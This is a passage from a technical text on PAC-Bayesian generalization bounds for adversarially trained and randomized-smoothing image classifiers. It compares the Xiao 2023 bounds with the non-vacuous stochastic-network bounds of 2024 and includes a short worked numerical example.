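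A PAC-Bayesian bound limits the average loss of a network whose weights are drawn at random. We choose one distribution over weights before seeing the data and another after training, and the bound grows with the divergence between them. If adding noise to the trained weights changes the average loss little, the second distribution can be broad, which keeps the divergence small.

The 2023 bound of Xiao and colleagues uses this method but gives a guarantee for a single, non-random network. This requires noise small enough to change every robust margin by less than $\gamma/2$. The permitted noise shrinks as the product of spectral norms grows, so the bound again depends on that product. For adversarially trained VGG networks, the bound is $3.23\times10^4$ on MNIST, $5.97\times10^{10}$ on CIFAR-10 and $1.66\times10^{13}$ on CIFAR-100.

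*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024) obtains bounds below 1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by changing the predictor. The new predictor keeps the weights random, which removes the product of norms. It also adds Gaussian noise to the input and predicts the class that the network chooses most often. If that class leads the others by a large enough margin, no $\ell_2$ attack within a known radius can change the prediction. Sampling gives an estimate of this margin, so the training side of the bound is computable.

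For example, suppose the average training loss is 0.10, where every prediction without a sufficient lead counts as an error, and the divergence and confidence terms divided by $n$ add up to 0.05. The bound on the adversarial error for new data is then about 0.22.

This is a useful certificate, but it does not explain the 58.90% gap. Its training term is an upper estimate of the adversarial loss, as in the surrogate bounds, so it does not bound the robust generalization gap. It also applies to random, smoothed networks under $\ell_2$ attacks, whereas the VGG networks were deterministic and faced $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

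An earlier paper, *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), also reports bounds below 1, but for risks that average over perturbations instead of taking the worst one. For ordinary losses, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) gives bounds for trained networks without compressing or randomizing them.
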